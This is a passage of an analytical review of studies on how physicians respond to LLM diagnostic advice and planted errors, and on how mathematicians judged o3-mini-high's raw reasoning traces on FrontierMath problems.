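The physicians who rated Deep-DxSearch's reasoning already knew the correct diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists who had to find the diagnosis themselves. The 101 participants worked in the United States and averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients, and most had advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model without special training for reasoning. Those who read the model's reasoning saw step-by-step explanations, not reasoning traces.

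### Four groups and twenty patients

The cases came from the Image Challenge, a public quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. The quiz is multiple-choice, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnosis, with no time limit. The team counted only fully correct answers, so "metabolic toxicity" did not count when the patient had manganese poisoning.

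The team assigned each radiologist at random to one of four groups:

- The control group (24 people) worked without a model.
- The short-answer group (24) saw GPT-4's reply to the prompt "Diagnose the patient", which averaged 63 words.
- The ranked-list group (30) saw five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, with a brief reason for each. The lists averaged 209 words.
- The step-by-step group (23) saw the reply to "Diagnose the patient and explain step-by-step", which averaged 189 words.

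Spitzer and colleagues print the advice for one patient, a 59-year-old woman with a melanoma of the eye that had spread to other organs. The step-by-step explanation reached that diagnosis and gave six reasons, most of which repeated the case description. One, under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", cited the removal of the eye, but surgeons had removed it partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis, and the description gave no laboratory result. The short answer also gave reasons, and concluded that a cancer had spread, probably from the eye and possibly from a melanoma. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not mention melanoma.

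According to the article, the short answers gave no reasons, very brief reasons or reasons that paraphrased the case. Comparing the short-answer and step-by-step groups therefore measures the effect of more explanation, rather than the effect of having any explanation.

### Two or three more patients diagnosed correctly

The step-by-step group's accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the control group, which had no model. That is two or three more patients diagnosed correctly out of 20. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, ran from 5.3 to 19.2 points. The step-by-step group was also 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the ranked-list group (3.2 to 16.3). Compared with the control group, accuracy was 5.0 points higher in the short-answer group (−1.8 to 11.8)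 and 2.5 points higher in the ranked-list group (−4.0 to 9.0), but neither difference was statistically significant.

The 7.2-point gain matters most here because both groups had a model and differed mainly in how much of its reasoning they read. It is also the least certain of the three gains, with a confidence interval that almost reaches zero and a p-value of 0.040. The four groups can be paired in six ways, and correcting for all six comparisons with the Holm method, which Eminovic and colleagues used in neuroradiology, would raise that p-value to 0.16. The gain over the control group would remain clearly significant after the correction. Spitzer and colleagues registered their hypotheses before the experiment, which limits their freedom to pick out favourable results, but they describe no such correction.

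Chance differences in skill could also have contributed, since each group had 23 to 30 people and nobody measured how well the groups diagnosed unaided. Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish. The article doesn't give this number for each group, so it is unclear whether more people dropped out of one group than another.

The gain also depends on how good GPT-4's advice was, and the model may have seen these cases in training, because the quiz is public. To check, the team cut the case descriptions off partway and asked the model to continue them. The continuations barely resembled the originals, which is good evidence that the model had not memorised the wording, but it could still have learned which disease went with which case.

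The model was also older than the article's dates suggest. Spitzer and colleagues write that the experiment ran from 21 November to 1 December 2025, but a preprint, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, had already reported the same number of answers and the same effects in March 2025, so the dates are probably mistaken. Judging by its version number, the GPT-4 model dates from early 2024, and newer models probably make fewer and different mistakes.

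### Whether the explanation exposed mistakes

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital where several of them work, said in a press release that short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence. If both claims are right, radiologists should have followed wrong advice less often after a step-by-step explanation than after a short answer.

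The team measured this as adherence, the share of answers in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. When the model gave a ranked list, only a match with its first diagnosis counted. The team also judged, separately from the diagnosis, whether each explanation was correct.

| Model's diagnosis | Model's explanation | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
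| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time with a step-by-step explanation, 30.6% with a short answer and 80.0% with a ranked list. The experiment therefore supports the hospital's warning about lists but not its warning about short answers. The claim that explanations expose errors holds only in comparison with lists.

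Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diseases because a list of five options looks complete. A step-by-step explanation gives the reasoning for one diagnosis and leaves the reader free to consider others. They also write that the lists gave no explicit reasoning for each option, although the list they print gives a reason for every one.

The lists may also have contained mistakes that radiologists would have made anyway. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients with the list prompt, five with the short prompt and four with the step-by-step prompt, so the groups did not see the same errors. For three of the seven, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. A radiologist deciding between two plausible diseases might have chosen the wrong one without any help. The article doesn't report how often the control group made the same wrong diagnoses, which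 would help to show whether radiologists followed the model or agreed with it by coincidence.

The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, even though the group given ranked lists adopted wrong diagnoses far more often than the others. Here too, ratings would have been a poor guide to how much the radiologists relied on the advice.

A second result is evidence against the idea that radiologists were checking the steps. When the model's diagnosis was correct and came with a step-by-step explanation, they gave that diagnosis 94.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong and 90.8% of the time if it was right. Spitzer and colleagues don't report the number of cases behind these percentages, but only a split of eight cases of each kind fits them, so half of the model's correct diagnoses came with an explanation that the team judged to be wrong.

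The radiologists may still have noticed the errors. A radiologist who recognises the disease on the scan can spot a false step in the explanation and rightly keep the diagnosis, but then the decision rests on the scan and owes little to the explanation. It would be more useful to test whether a false step helps radiologists notice a wrong diagnosis, but the step-by-step group had only four cases with a wrong diagnosis, and the explanations were wrong in all four.

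### Where the 7.2 points came from

GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly (80%) with the prompt that produced step-by-step explanations and 15 (75%) with the short prompt. If every radiologist had simply copied the model's diagnosis, the step-by-step group would have scored 5 percentage points higher.

Real radiologists do not copy every answer, so a fairer estimate should account for how often they followed the advice. The group sizes and adherence percentages are enough to calculate the counts, and from those the measures of reliance for each group.

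| | Short answer | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 320 of 360 (88.9%) | 340 of 368 (92.4%) |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance rate) | 34 of 120 (28.3%) | 28 of 92 (30.4%) |
| False trust | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Discrimination | 60.6 points | 62.0 points |

A radiologist who gives the same diagnosis as a model that is right should score a correct answer. Following right advice therefore produced 340 correct answers out of 460 in the step-by-step group (73.9%) and 320 out of 480 in the short-answer group (66.7%). The difference is 7.2 points, which is the group's entire advantage. It has two parts:

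- More right advice: 5 points × 88.9% = 4.4 points
- Right advice followed more often: 80% × (92.4% − 88.9%) = 2.8 points

So about three-fifths of the gain came from better advice, and the rest came from radiologists accepting correct advice more often. Radiologists' correct answers despite wrong advice did not contribute to the gap, because they must have made up about the same share of all answers in both groups. The step-by-step group reached that share with wrong advice on four cases rather than five, so its radiologists may have corrected the model slightly more often per case. But these were not the same cases, and some may have been easier than others.

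The radiologists' discrimination hardly changed either. Those with step-by-step explanations followed slightly more of both the right and the wrong advice. Their false trust was lower mainly because GPT-4 gave them fewer wrong diagnoses to accept.

Spitzer and colleagues also report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time, so the step-by-step group must have given fewer than 368 correct answers out of 460. Of these, 340 came from following right advice. The group also rejected a wrong diagnosis 64 times, but the radiologists then had to find the right one themselves, and they did so fewer than 28 times. They rejected a right diagnosis 28 times, so they lost more correct answers than they gained by overruling the model.

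This calculation assumes that the team judged matches and correct answers consistently. It also rests on few cases, and one patient accounts for a quarter of the step-by-step group's figure for wrong advice. Explanations may sometimes help radiologists catch errors, but the calculation shows that the main result can be explained without this effect.

### Two analyses that allow for better advice

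Spitzer and colleagues knew that the prompts differed in accuracy and tried to allow for this in two ways, with different results.

The first was a logistic regression, which modeled the chance of a correct answer based on the format of the advice, whether its diagnosis was right and whether its explanation was right. Radiologists were still more likely to answer correctly with step-by-step explanations than with short answers. The coefficient was 0.504 (0.094 to 0.914, p = 0.016), which means the odds of a correct answer were about 65% higher. A radiologist who was right 70% of the time with short answers would be right about 79% of the time with step-by-step explanations. The coefficient against ranked lists was larger, at 1.014.

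This is the best evidence for the paper's claim, since it compares advice of the same correctness. But controlling for whether the explanation was correct may have exaggerated the effect. By the counts that fit the published percentages, the team judged 12 of the 20 step-by-step explanations to be wrong, against only 5 of the 20 short answers. Longer explanations have more room for mistakes. If radiologists usually did worse when an explanation was wrong, as they did with short answers and ranked lists, the regression would predict poor results for the step-by-step group and attribute its good results to the format. Some of the apparent benefit could therefore come from radiologists following a right diagnosis despite a faulty explanation, which would not show that they read the explanation critically.

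The regression also can't fully account for differences between patients. A case that GPT-4 diagnosed correctly only when it reasoned in steps may have been harder than one it always got right, and the article doesn't say whether the regression adjusted for difficulty.

The second analysis removed the problem by keeping only the patients for whom the diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. The published percentages are consistent with eight patients remaining. Accuracy was 77.6% in the control group, 89.6% with short answers, 94.0% with step-by-step explanations and 95.8% with ranked lists. The step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

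Spitzer and colleagues fairly object that this excludes the cases where the model's support made the most difference. Eight patients are also too few to rule out a modest effect, especially when most radiologists diagnosed them correctly, so the 4.4-point gap between short answers and step-by-step explanations could be real. But such high scores suggest that the advice was right for most or all of these patients, so we can learn almost nothing from the analysis about the effect of wrong advice. Radiologists did best with the ranked lists on these cases, which fits the authors' remark that lists may suit a more accurate model.

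Another regression controlled for the time radiologists took, the length of the advice and the length of their answers. The advantage of step-by-step explanations over no model fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points (interval 1.0 to 8.1). Their advantage over short answers was 2.5 points, with no interval reported. This analysis is hard to interpret because the formats differ largely in the length of the advice, so controlling for length may remove part of the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

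When the team instead controlled for radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar traits, the advantage over the control group was 15.1 points (7.0 to 23.2). The article also reports comparisons with the other formats from this analysis, but it gives 7.0 points for two of them, so at least one must be wrong.

### Experience and specialization

All the participants were experts, so the experiment can't compare experts with lay readers. But it can show whether more experienced radiologists benefited less, perhaps because they already knew the answers. The team split the participants into 46 with less than 12 years of experience in radiology and 53 with 12 or more. At both experience levels, the step-by-step group tended to be more accurate than the control and ranked-list groups. The pattern was similar for radiologists with basic and advanced computer skills, and for patients who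 were easier or harder to diagnose.

Spitzer and colleagues reasonably call the effects "largely consistent", but the study was too small to detect small differences between subgroups. Its 46 radiologists were split among four formats, leaving only about a dozen in each. The article also doesn't break adherence down by experience, so it leaves open the more important question of whether senior radiologists were better at rejecting wrong advice.

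The radiologists could name several areas of specialization, and 57 chose general radiology. Across all 20 patients, these generalists did better with step-by-step explanations than with ranked lists (p = 0.011). Their advantage with step-by-step explanations over short answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0504).

The team also analyzed radiologists with a subspecialty, such as neuroradiology or abdominal imaging, counting only the patients who matched it. The article gives 66 such specialists, but this appears to be the total across subspecialties, which would count a radiologist with two subspecialties twice. Specialists with step-by-step explanations were 13.0 points more accurate than specialists with no model (p = 0.003). The gain was 7.9 points with short answers (p = 0.057) and 3.7 points with ranked lists (p = 0.351).

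Specialists diagnosing cases in their own field therefore gained about as much from the step-by-step explanations as the whole sample did, which suggests that GPT-4 could give them useful information. But they did only about 5 points better with step-by-step explanations than with short answers, and part of that difference again reflects better advice. The article reports no test of this difference. It also doesn't report how often specialists followed wrong advice, so it is unclear whether their knowledge protected them from it.

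### Better explanations for wrong suggestions

A later radiology study examined how expertise and the quality of an explanation affect whether readers accept wrong advice. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and her colleagues published it in *Radiology* in August 2026. According to *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ten readers with different levels of expertise diagnosed 100 chest cases and saw a model's suggested diagnosis with a written rationale. The suggestions came either from GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model that worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, or from GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

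This design has two advantages over the one Spitzer and colleagues used. Some readers' first diagnoses were recorded, so it is possible to see when they changed their minds. The weaker model also gave far more wrong suggestions than the four to seven per format that Spitzer and colleagues had.

Better rationales made readers more likely to accept the suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. Higher-quality rationales were associated with lower odds of rejecting correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and higher odds of accepting incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). For instance, if readers accepted a wrong suggestion 40% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to about 53%, presumably with one extra point on the study's five-point quality scale.

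In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in her chest wall. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the mistake. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection in a man with diabetes, and its rationale scored 5. Three of five readers had the wrong diagnosis at first, but all five ended with the right one.

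More expert readers, by contrast, were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower the same 40% to about 26%. Song's team concludes that expertise "may serve as a safeguard against persuasive but incorrect rationales". This is more direct evidence that expertise protects readers than the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues provides, but it comes from only ten readers, and the news article doesn't say how the more expert readers differed from the less expert ones.

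The finding about rationales is also tentative because the team did not deliberately vary their quality. Models probably write better rationales for plausible mistakes than for absurd ones, so readers may have accepted those suggestions because the diagnosis was plausible, regardless of the rationale. The figures for faulty explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment have the same weakness, because the model's own mistakes determined which patients came with bad advice. Trials that deliberately plant errors in the advice avoid this problem, since the researchers choose which doctors see the errors.

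## Physicians receive advice with planted errors

Researchers put mistakes into some of a model's good answers and randomly assign doctors to see either the original or the altered versions. Both groups diagnose the same patients, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain why one group does worse. The researchers also know where each mistake is and can plant as many as they need.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial in Pakistan and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to word requests to them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o or use only conventional reference sources. The recommendations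 included an answer and its rationale but no reasoning trace, because GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. According to the medical digest NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

Half the physicians received GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes these as "subtle yet clinically significant" errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

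### A loss of 14 points

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
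| Likeliest diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the altered cases was twice as large, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the most likely diagnosis. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice would be even larger, since some physicians in each group never consulted the advice they were offered. Scores also varied more in the group with errors (standard deviation 30.5, compared with 19.7), as one would expect if some physicians caught a mistake and kept most of their points while others followed it and lost them.

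The scoring system weighted the final diagnosis heavily, with 18 points for the best diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and at most 1 for each next step, according to the registry entry. An earlier registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave 2 points for the best diagnosis, the same as for a good next step. The new weights suit a trial of whether physicians adopt wrong diagnoses, and the team introduced them before it finished recruiting. But they probably made the gap in the reasoning score larger than the original weights would have.

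The interval for the 14-point difference may also be too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if all 264 answers, six from each of 44 physicians, were independent. But a good diagnostician tends to do well on several cases, so these answers contain less information than 264 answers from different people would. However, adjusting for differences between cases can validly narrow an interval, and even a much wider one would probably exclude zero.

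The abstract does not report results by years of experience. Splitting each group of 22 physicians into junior and senior doctors would have left about 11 people in each subgroup, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

### Harm from bad advice or loss of good advice

The trial had no group that worked without a model. Physicians with unaltered advice had useful help on all six cases, while the others had it on only three, so some of the gap could reflect lost help. A physician who rejected a bad recommendation and then failed to find the diagnosis would have scored as badly as one who copied the mistake.

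How much this matters depends on how much physicians gain from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, the physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the model alone scored 92%. If the physicians in Pakistan gained as little from good advice, the bad advice must have caused most of the 14-point loss. But they had 20 hours of training and received ready-made recommendations, so they may have gained more.

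Sánchez counts the trial among the evidence of harm but warns that this evidence comes from "single or design-limited studies" and does not establish how large the harm is. The warning seems fair, because the trial provides good evidence that changing the advice changed the diagnoses but weaker evidence that doctors did worse than they would have done alone.

### A warning light beside the advice

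In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues posted a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge is a cue that steers people's choices without restricting them. The team gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. This time all the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the groups differed only in the nudge.

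The nudge began by showing physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, which the team hoped would give them realistic expectations. Each recommendation then came with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, with red for low confidence. The team averaged ratings from three language models of different families.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The abstract doesn't report either group's score, so it doesn't show how often the control group adopted the planted errors. The participants' data, which the team has promised to release when a journal publishes the article, could show this. The trial also had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show whether physicians resisted ChatGPT-5.1's altered advice any better than the earlier group had resisted GPT-4o's. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating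 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the registry entry updated in March 2026, lists a target of 50 physicians. The final number was higher, and the abstract doesn't explain why.

The gain doesn't show that the physicians read the advice more critically. A physician who sees a red light can distrust a recommendation without finding anything wrong with it, relying on the three models' checks rather than her own training. That may be useful in a hospital. The lights may work less well on mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own than on planted errors, because other models could make the same mistakes and show a green light.

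### Radiologists with wrong ratings

The best-known evidence on years of experience comes from an older experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a heatmap (a coloured overlay) and a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested, but no written reasoning.

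The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Radiologists in the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop |
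|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were within three points of each other, so experience made a real difference only when the suggestions were wrong. On those images, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Moderate experience gave very little protection against wrong suggestions overall, although when the suggested category was too high, the moderately experienced readers followed it significantly less than the inexperienced ones did.

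The over-reliance rates were at most 80%, 75% and 55%, because a reader who missed the right category may have picked a third one instead of the machine's. The experiment also didn't test readers without the machine's suggestions. The correct suggestions may have raised the less experienced readers' accuracy to about 80%, so this figure doesn't show how well they would have rated the 12 images alone. The result for very experienced readers comes from only five people.

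### Experience in later studies

Two years later, Kim, Schramm and colleagues included the unaided readings that the earlier study lacked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Each read every scan with and without commercial detection software, at least four weeks apart. The team deliberately chose the scans so that the software itself had raised false alarms on half of them.

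The radiologists rated the places that the software had wrongly marked. Without the software, the three residents, who had a year or less of experience in neuroradiology, called these places certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in 7. The count for the three certified general radiologists fell from 18 to 14, and the count for the three certified neuroradiologists stayed at 19. On this measure, experience appears to have protected the neuroradiologists, but there were only three of them.

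The residents also gained the most from the software, finding 69% of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with its help. A hospital that withheld the tool from junior doctors to protect them from false alarms would lose those extra detections. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons even if they doubted them.

Neuroradiologists may have resisted the planted errors better than the very experienced mammogram readers because a false alarm marks one spot, which a specialist can inspect and dismiss. A wrong BI-RADS category applies to the whole image, and choosing between neighbouring categories is often a matter of judgement.

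In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Every case had a version with a sensible estimate and a version with a wrong one, and each resident saw one of the two, chosen at random. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with sensible estimates and 45.3% of cases with wrong ones. Those in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3%. When the case was a cancer, the junior residents' figure fell from 92% to 48%, which in a clinic could mean missed cancers.

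Surprisingly, residents with four or five years of training resisted wrong advice almost perfectly when radiologists with more than 15 years had not, perhaps because the residents' task was easier. They read a description of the findings rather than an image, so the step where the mammogram readers probably went wrong was already done. The wrong estimates were also blatant. They differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the senior residents' median confidence in them was 1 out of 5. The rotation may also matter more than the years of training, but the study can't separate the two.

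Two other studies had similar results. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found that incorrect AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* gave primary care physicians and medical students advice on ear infections that was right 86% of the time. Students, followed by the least experienced physicians, accepted wrong advice most often. They were also the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right, so they had trouble telling right advice from wrong and were not simply too trusting.

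More experienced readers can also make mistakes by relying on their own judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet), examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision that the AI agreed with (p = 0.042). A trial that measures only responses to wrong advice would miss these errors.

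*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 study of skin diagnoses with written AI explanations. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, but physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. The physicians in Pakistan could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked, so some may have read its recommendation before thinking about the case. The number who did so could affect the results as much as the physicians' level of experience.

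### What planted errors distort

Random assignment makes these trials the strongest test of whether doctors can resist bad advice, but the results depend on how often the researchers make the advice wrong and what kinds of errors they plant.

In both trials by Qazi and colleagues, up to half the advice was wrong, and in the mammography experiment 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Doctors who use a good model will see errors far less often. The trials may understate the danger of a system that is nearly always right, because a doctor who catches one planted error early may become suspicious and catch the next. They may also overstate the danger, because mistakes about invented patients harm nobody and doctors might check more carefully on the ward.

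False trust depends on how often the advice is wrong, so any figure for it from these trials would not apply in a clinic. The trials can still estimate the over-reliance rate if they record which answers doctors adopted.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. In the first trial, the researchers meant the errors to be ones that trained doctors could identify. A person who changes the diagnosis in a good answer may leave behind a detail that fits the original diagnosis. A model's own mistake comes with an argument that led to it or at least agrees with it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, chose surgery before heparin at the end of a mostly sound account of the patient's condition. Models also tend to make mistakes on cases that doctors find hard.

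Researchers could keep the advantages of random assignment without writing the errors themselves. A model that answers the same question many times will sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, so they could collect both kinds of answer to each case and randomly choose which one each doctor sees. If they used a reasoning model, doctors could also read the trace it generated before each answer.

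## Fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini-high's raw traces

In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) report what 14 mathematicians thought of 29 reasoning traces from o3-mini-high, which was OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini set to reason at length. The mathematicians read the traces for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Nobody planted errors in the traces, so all the mistakes were the model's own. OpenAI normally hides its models' traces, but it sent these to Epoch unedited, so the readers saw every dead end and repetition.

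Few mathematicians get to read raw traces like these. In October 2026 OpenAI published papers on hundreds of open mathematical problems, most of which it claimed to have solved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number at 372 and found that only ten came with a compressed summary of the model's attempts, which OpenAI labels "reasoning traces". Later that month mathematicians met in London to discuss the future of their field. Many complained that AI companies were publishing almost impenetrable papers and keeping details secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

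### The problems and the ratings

The problems came from FrontierMath, a collection that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians and keeps mostly private. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Each has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula, that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a right answer earns one point and a wrong or missing one earns nothing, so the quality of the reasoning does not affect the score.

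o3-mini-high answered 13 of the 29 problems correctly. The mathematicians rated the traces on several questions. The counts in the last column are estimates from the percentages that Ho and colleagues published.

| Judgement | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 3 or more out of 5 for invoking relevant results | about 66% of all traces | 19 of 29 |
| Contained hallucinations | about 75% of all traces | 22 of 29 |
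| Solved the problem entirely as intended | more than half of the correct traces | at least 7 of 13 |
| Came very close to a correct solution | about 18% of the incorrect traces | 3 of 16 |

The mathematicians all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. It often found the right theorem even when the problem's author had deliberately obscured which one to use. But its style was informal. It tried quick experiments, wrote code to test ideas and phrased its thoughts loosely, and one mathematician called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner".

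The model's hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, were often misremembered terms and formulas. It sometimes wrote "(…)" in place of part of a formula it couldn't recall. It also tried to fetch web pages that did not exist.

Hallucinations were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Even if all 16 wrong answers came with one, about six of the 13 right answers must have too.

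The mathematicians also rated how human the reasoning looked, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (indistinguishable from a mathematician's). Their opinions varied with the trace as well as the reader. Some saw curiosity and a willingness to try different approaches. Another described a trace in which the model kept writing that it had finished, but occasionally expressed doubt and redid some arithmetic. Ho and colleagues concede that a person's private thoughts might look neurotic too, but doubt that they would loop like this.

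### A right answer from an unproved guess

Ho and colleagues use "cheesing" to mean reaching an answer by what is essentially a guess, without the reasoning the problem was meant to require.

Suppose a model has to find how many ways dominoes can cover a strip two squares high and 20 squares long. It counts the ways for strips of length one to five and gets 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Each of the last three numbers is the sum of the two before it, so the model continues the pattern to the twentieth term and submits 10,946.

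The answer is correct, and the missing proof is short. The right-hand end of the strip holds either one upright domino, which leaves a strip one square shorter, or two stacked flat dominoes, which leave a strip two squares shorter. The number of tilings for any length is therefore the sum of the numbers for the previous two lengths. The model never gave this argument and relied instead on a pattern in five small cases.

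The same method can fail. Suppose we mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at one place inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, doubling each time. But six points give 31, and eight give 99 rather than the 128 that doubling predicts.

Someone who checks only the answers would mark the first right and the second wrong, without noticing that the model had guessed from a pattern both times. He might conclude that it understands dominoes and trust it with a strip of a different shape, where the pattern doesn't hold. A mathematician who reads the traces can see that neither contains a proof, but to learn which answer is wrong she still has to find a proof or test more cases.

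To decide how suspicious to be of an unproved pattern, she would need to know how often such guesses turn out wrong. She can't learn this from the survey, because Ho and colleagues report the cheesing ratings only for the 13 correct answers. At most six of those involved any cheesing. In one case, the model made a correct conjecture and applied it without trying to prove it.

It is debatable whether this was a fault. Mathematicians routinely guess a result from small cases before they prove it, and a FrontierMath problem asks for an answer, so a proof would not have raised the model's score. Epoch designed the problems to resist guessing, but the paper that introduced the benchmark reported an exception. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, Glazer and other mathematicians wrote that a few simple simulations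 had been enough to guess the answer to one problem. They argued that this was rare, because models that solved at most 2% of the problems could not be guessing successfully very often.

Right answers can also come from a false step, which is harder to spot than a missing proof. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* measured this in small models trained from scratch on artificial school problems, where a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces, and over half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic. They failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A model that adds the manatees where it should add the glands still gets the right total, and checking the sums won't reveal the mistake.

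These models were tiny and had trained on nothing else, so the percentage is weak evidence about o3-mini. But the gap between right answers and valid traces widened as the problems became harder than those in training. If larger models behave similarly, false steps would be most common on hard problems, where readers are least able to check the reasoning.

### The well-read graduate student

One mathematician compared o3-mini-high to a keen graduate student who has read widely and can name many results and authors. This is impressive at first, but experts soon realise that the student has not absorbed the material and is "unable to extend or apply it in a novel way". Most of the others also noticed a lack of creativity or depth. One wrote that the model had a handful of favourite ideas and made no real progress once it had tried them all.

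The comparison implies that readers judge a trace in two stages. They first notice that it mentions many theorems, and those with enough expertise then see that the theorems add nothing to the argument. Lay readers may never reach the second stage. If so, they would trust the model more than experts do because of apparent learning that experts discount.

That is a conjecture. Epoch tested no lay readers and didn't record the mathematicians' first impressions, so the evidence for the two stages is one reader's description of how experts react.

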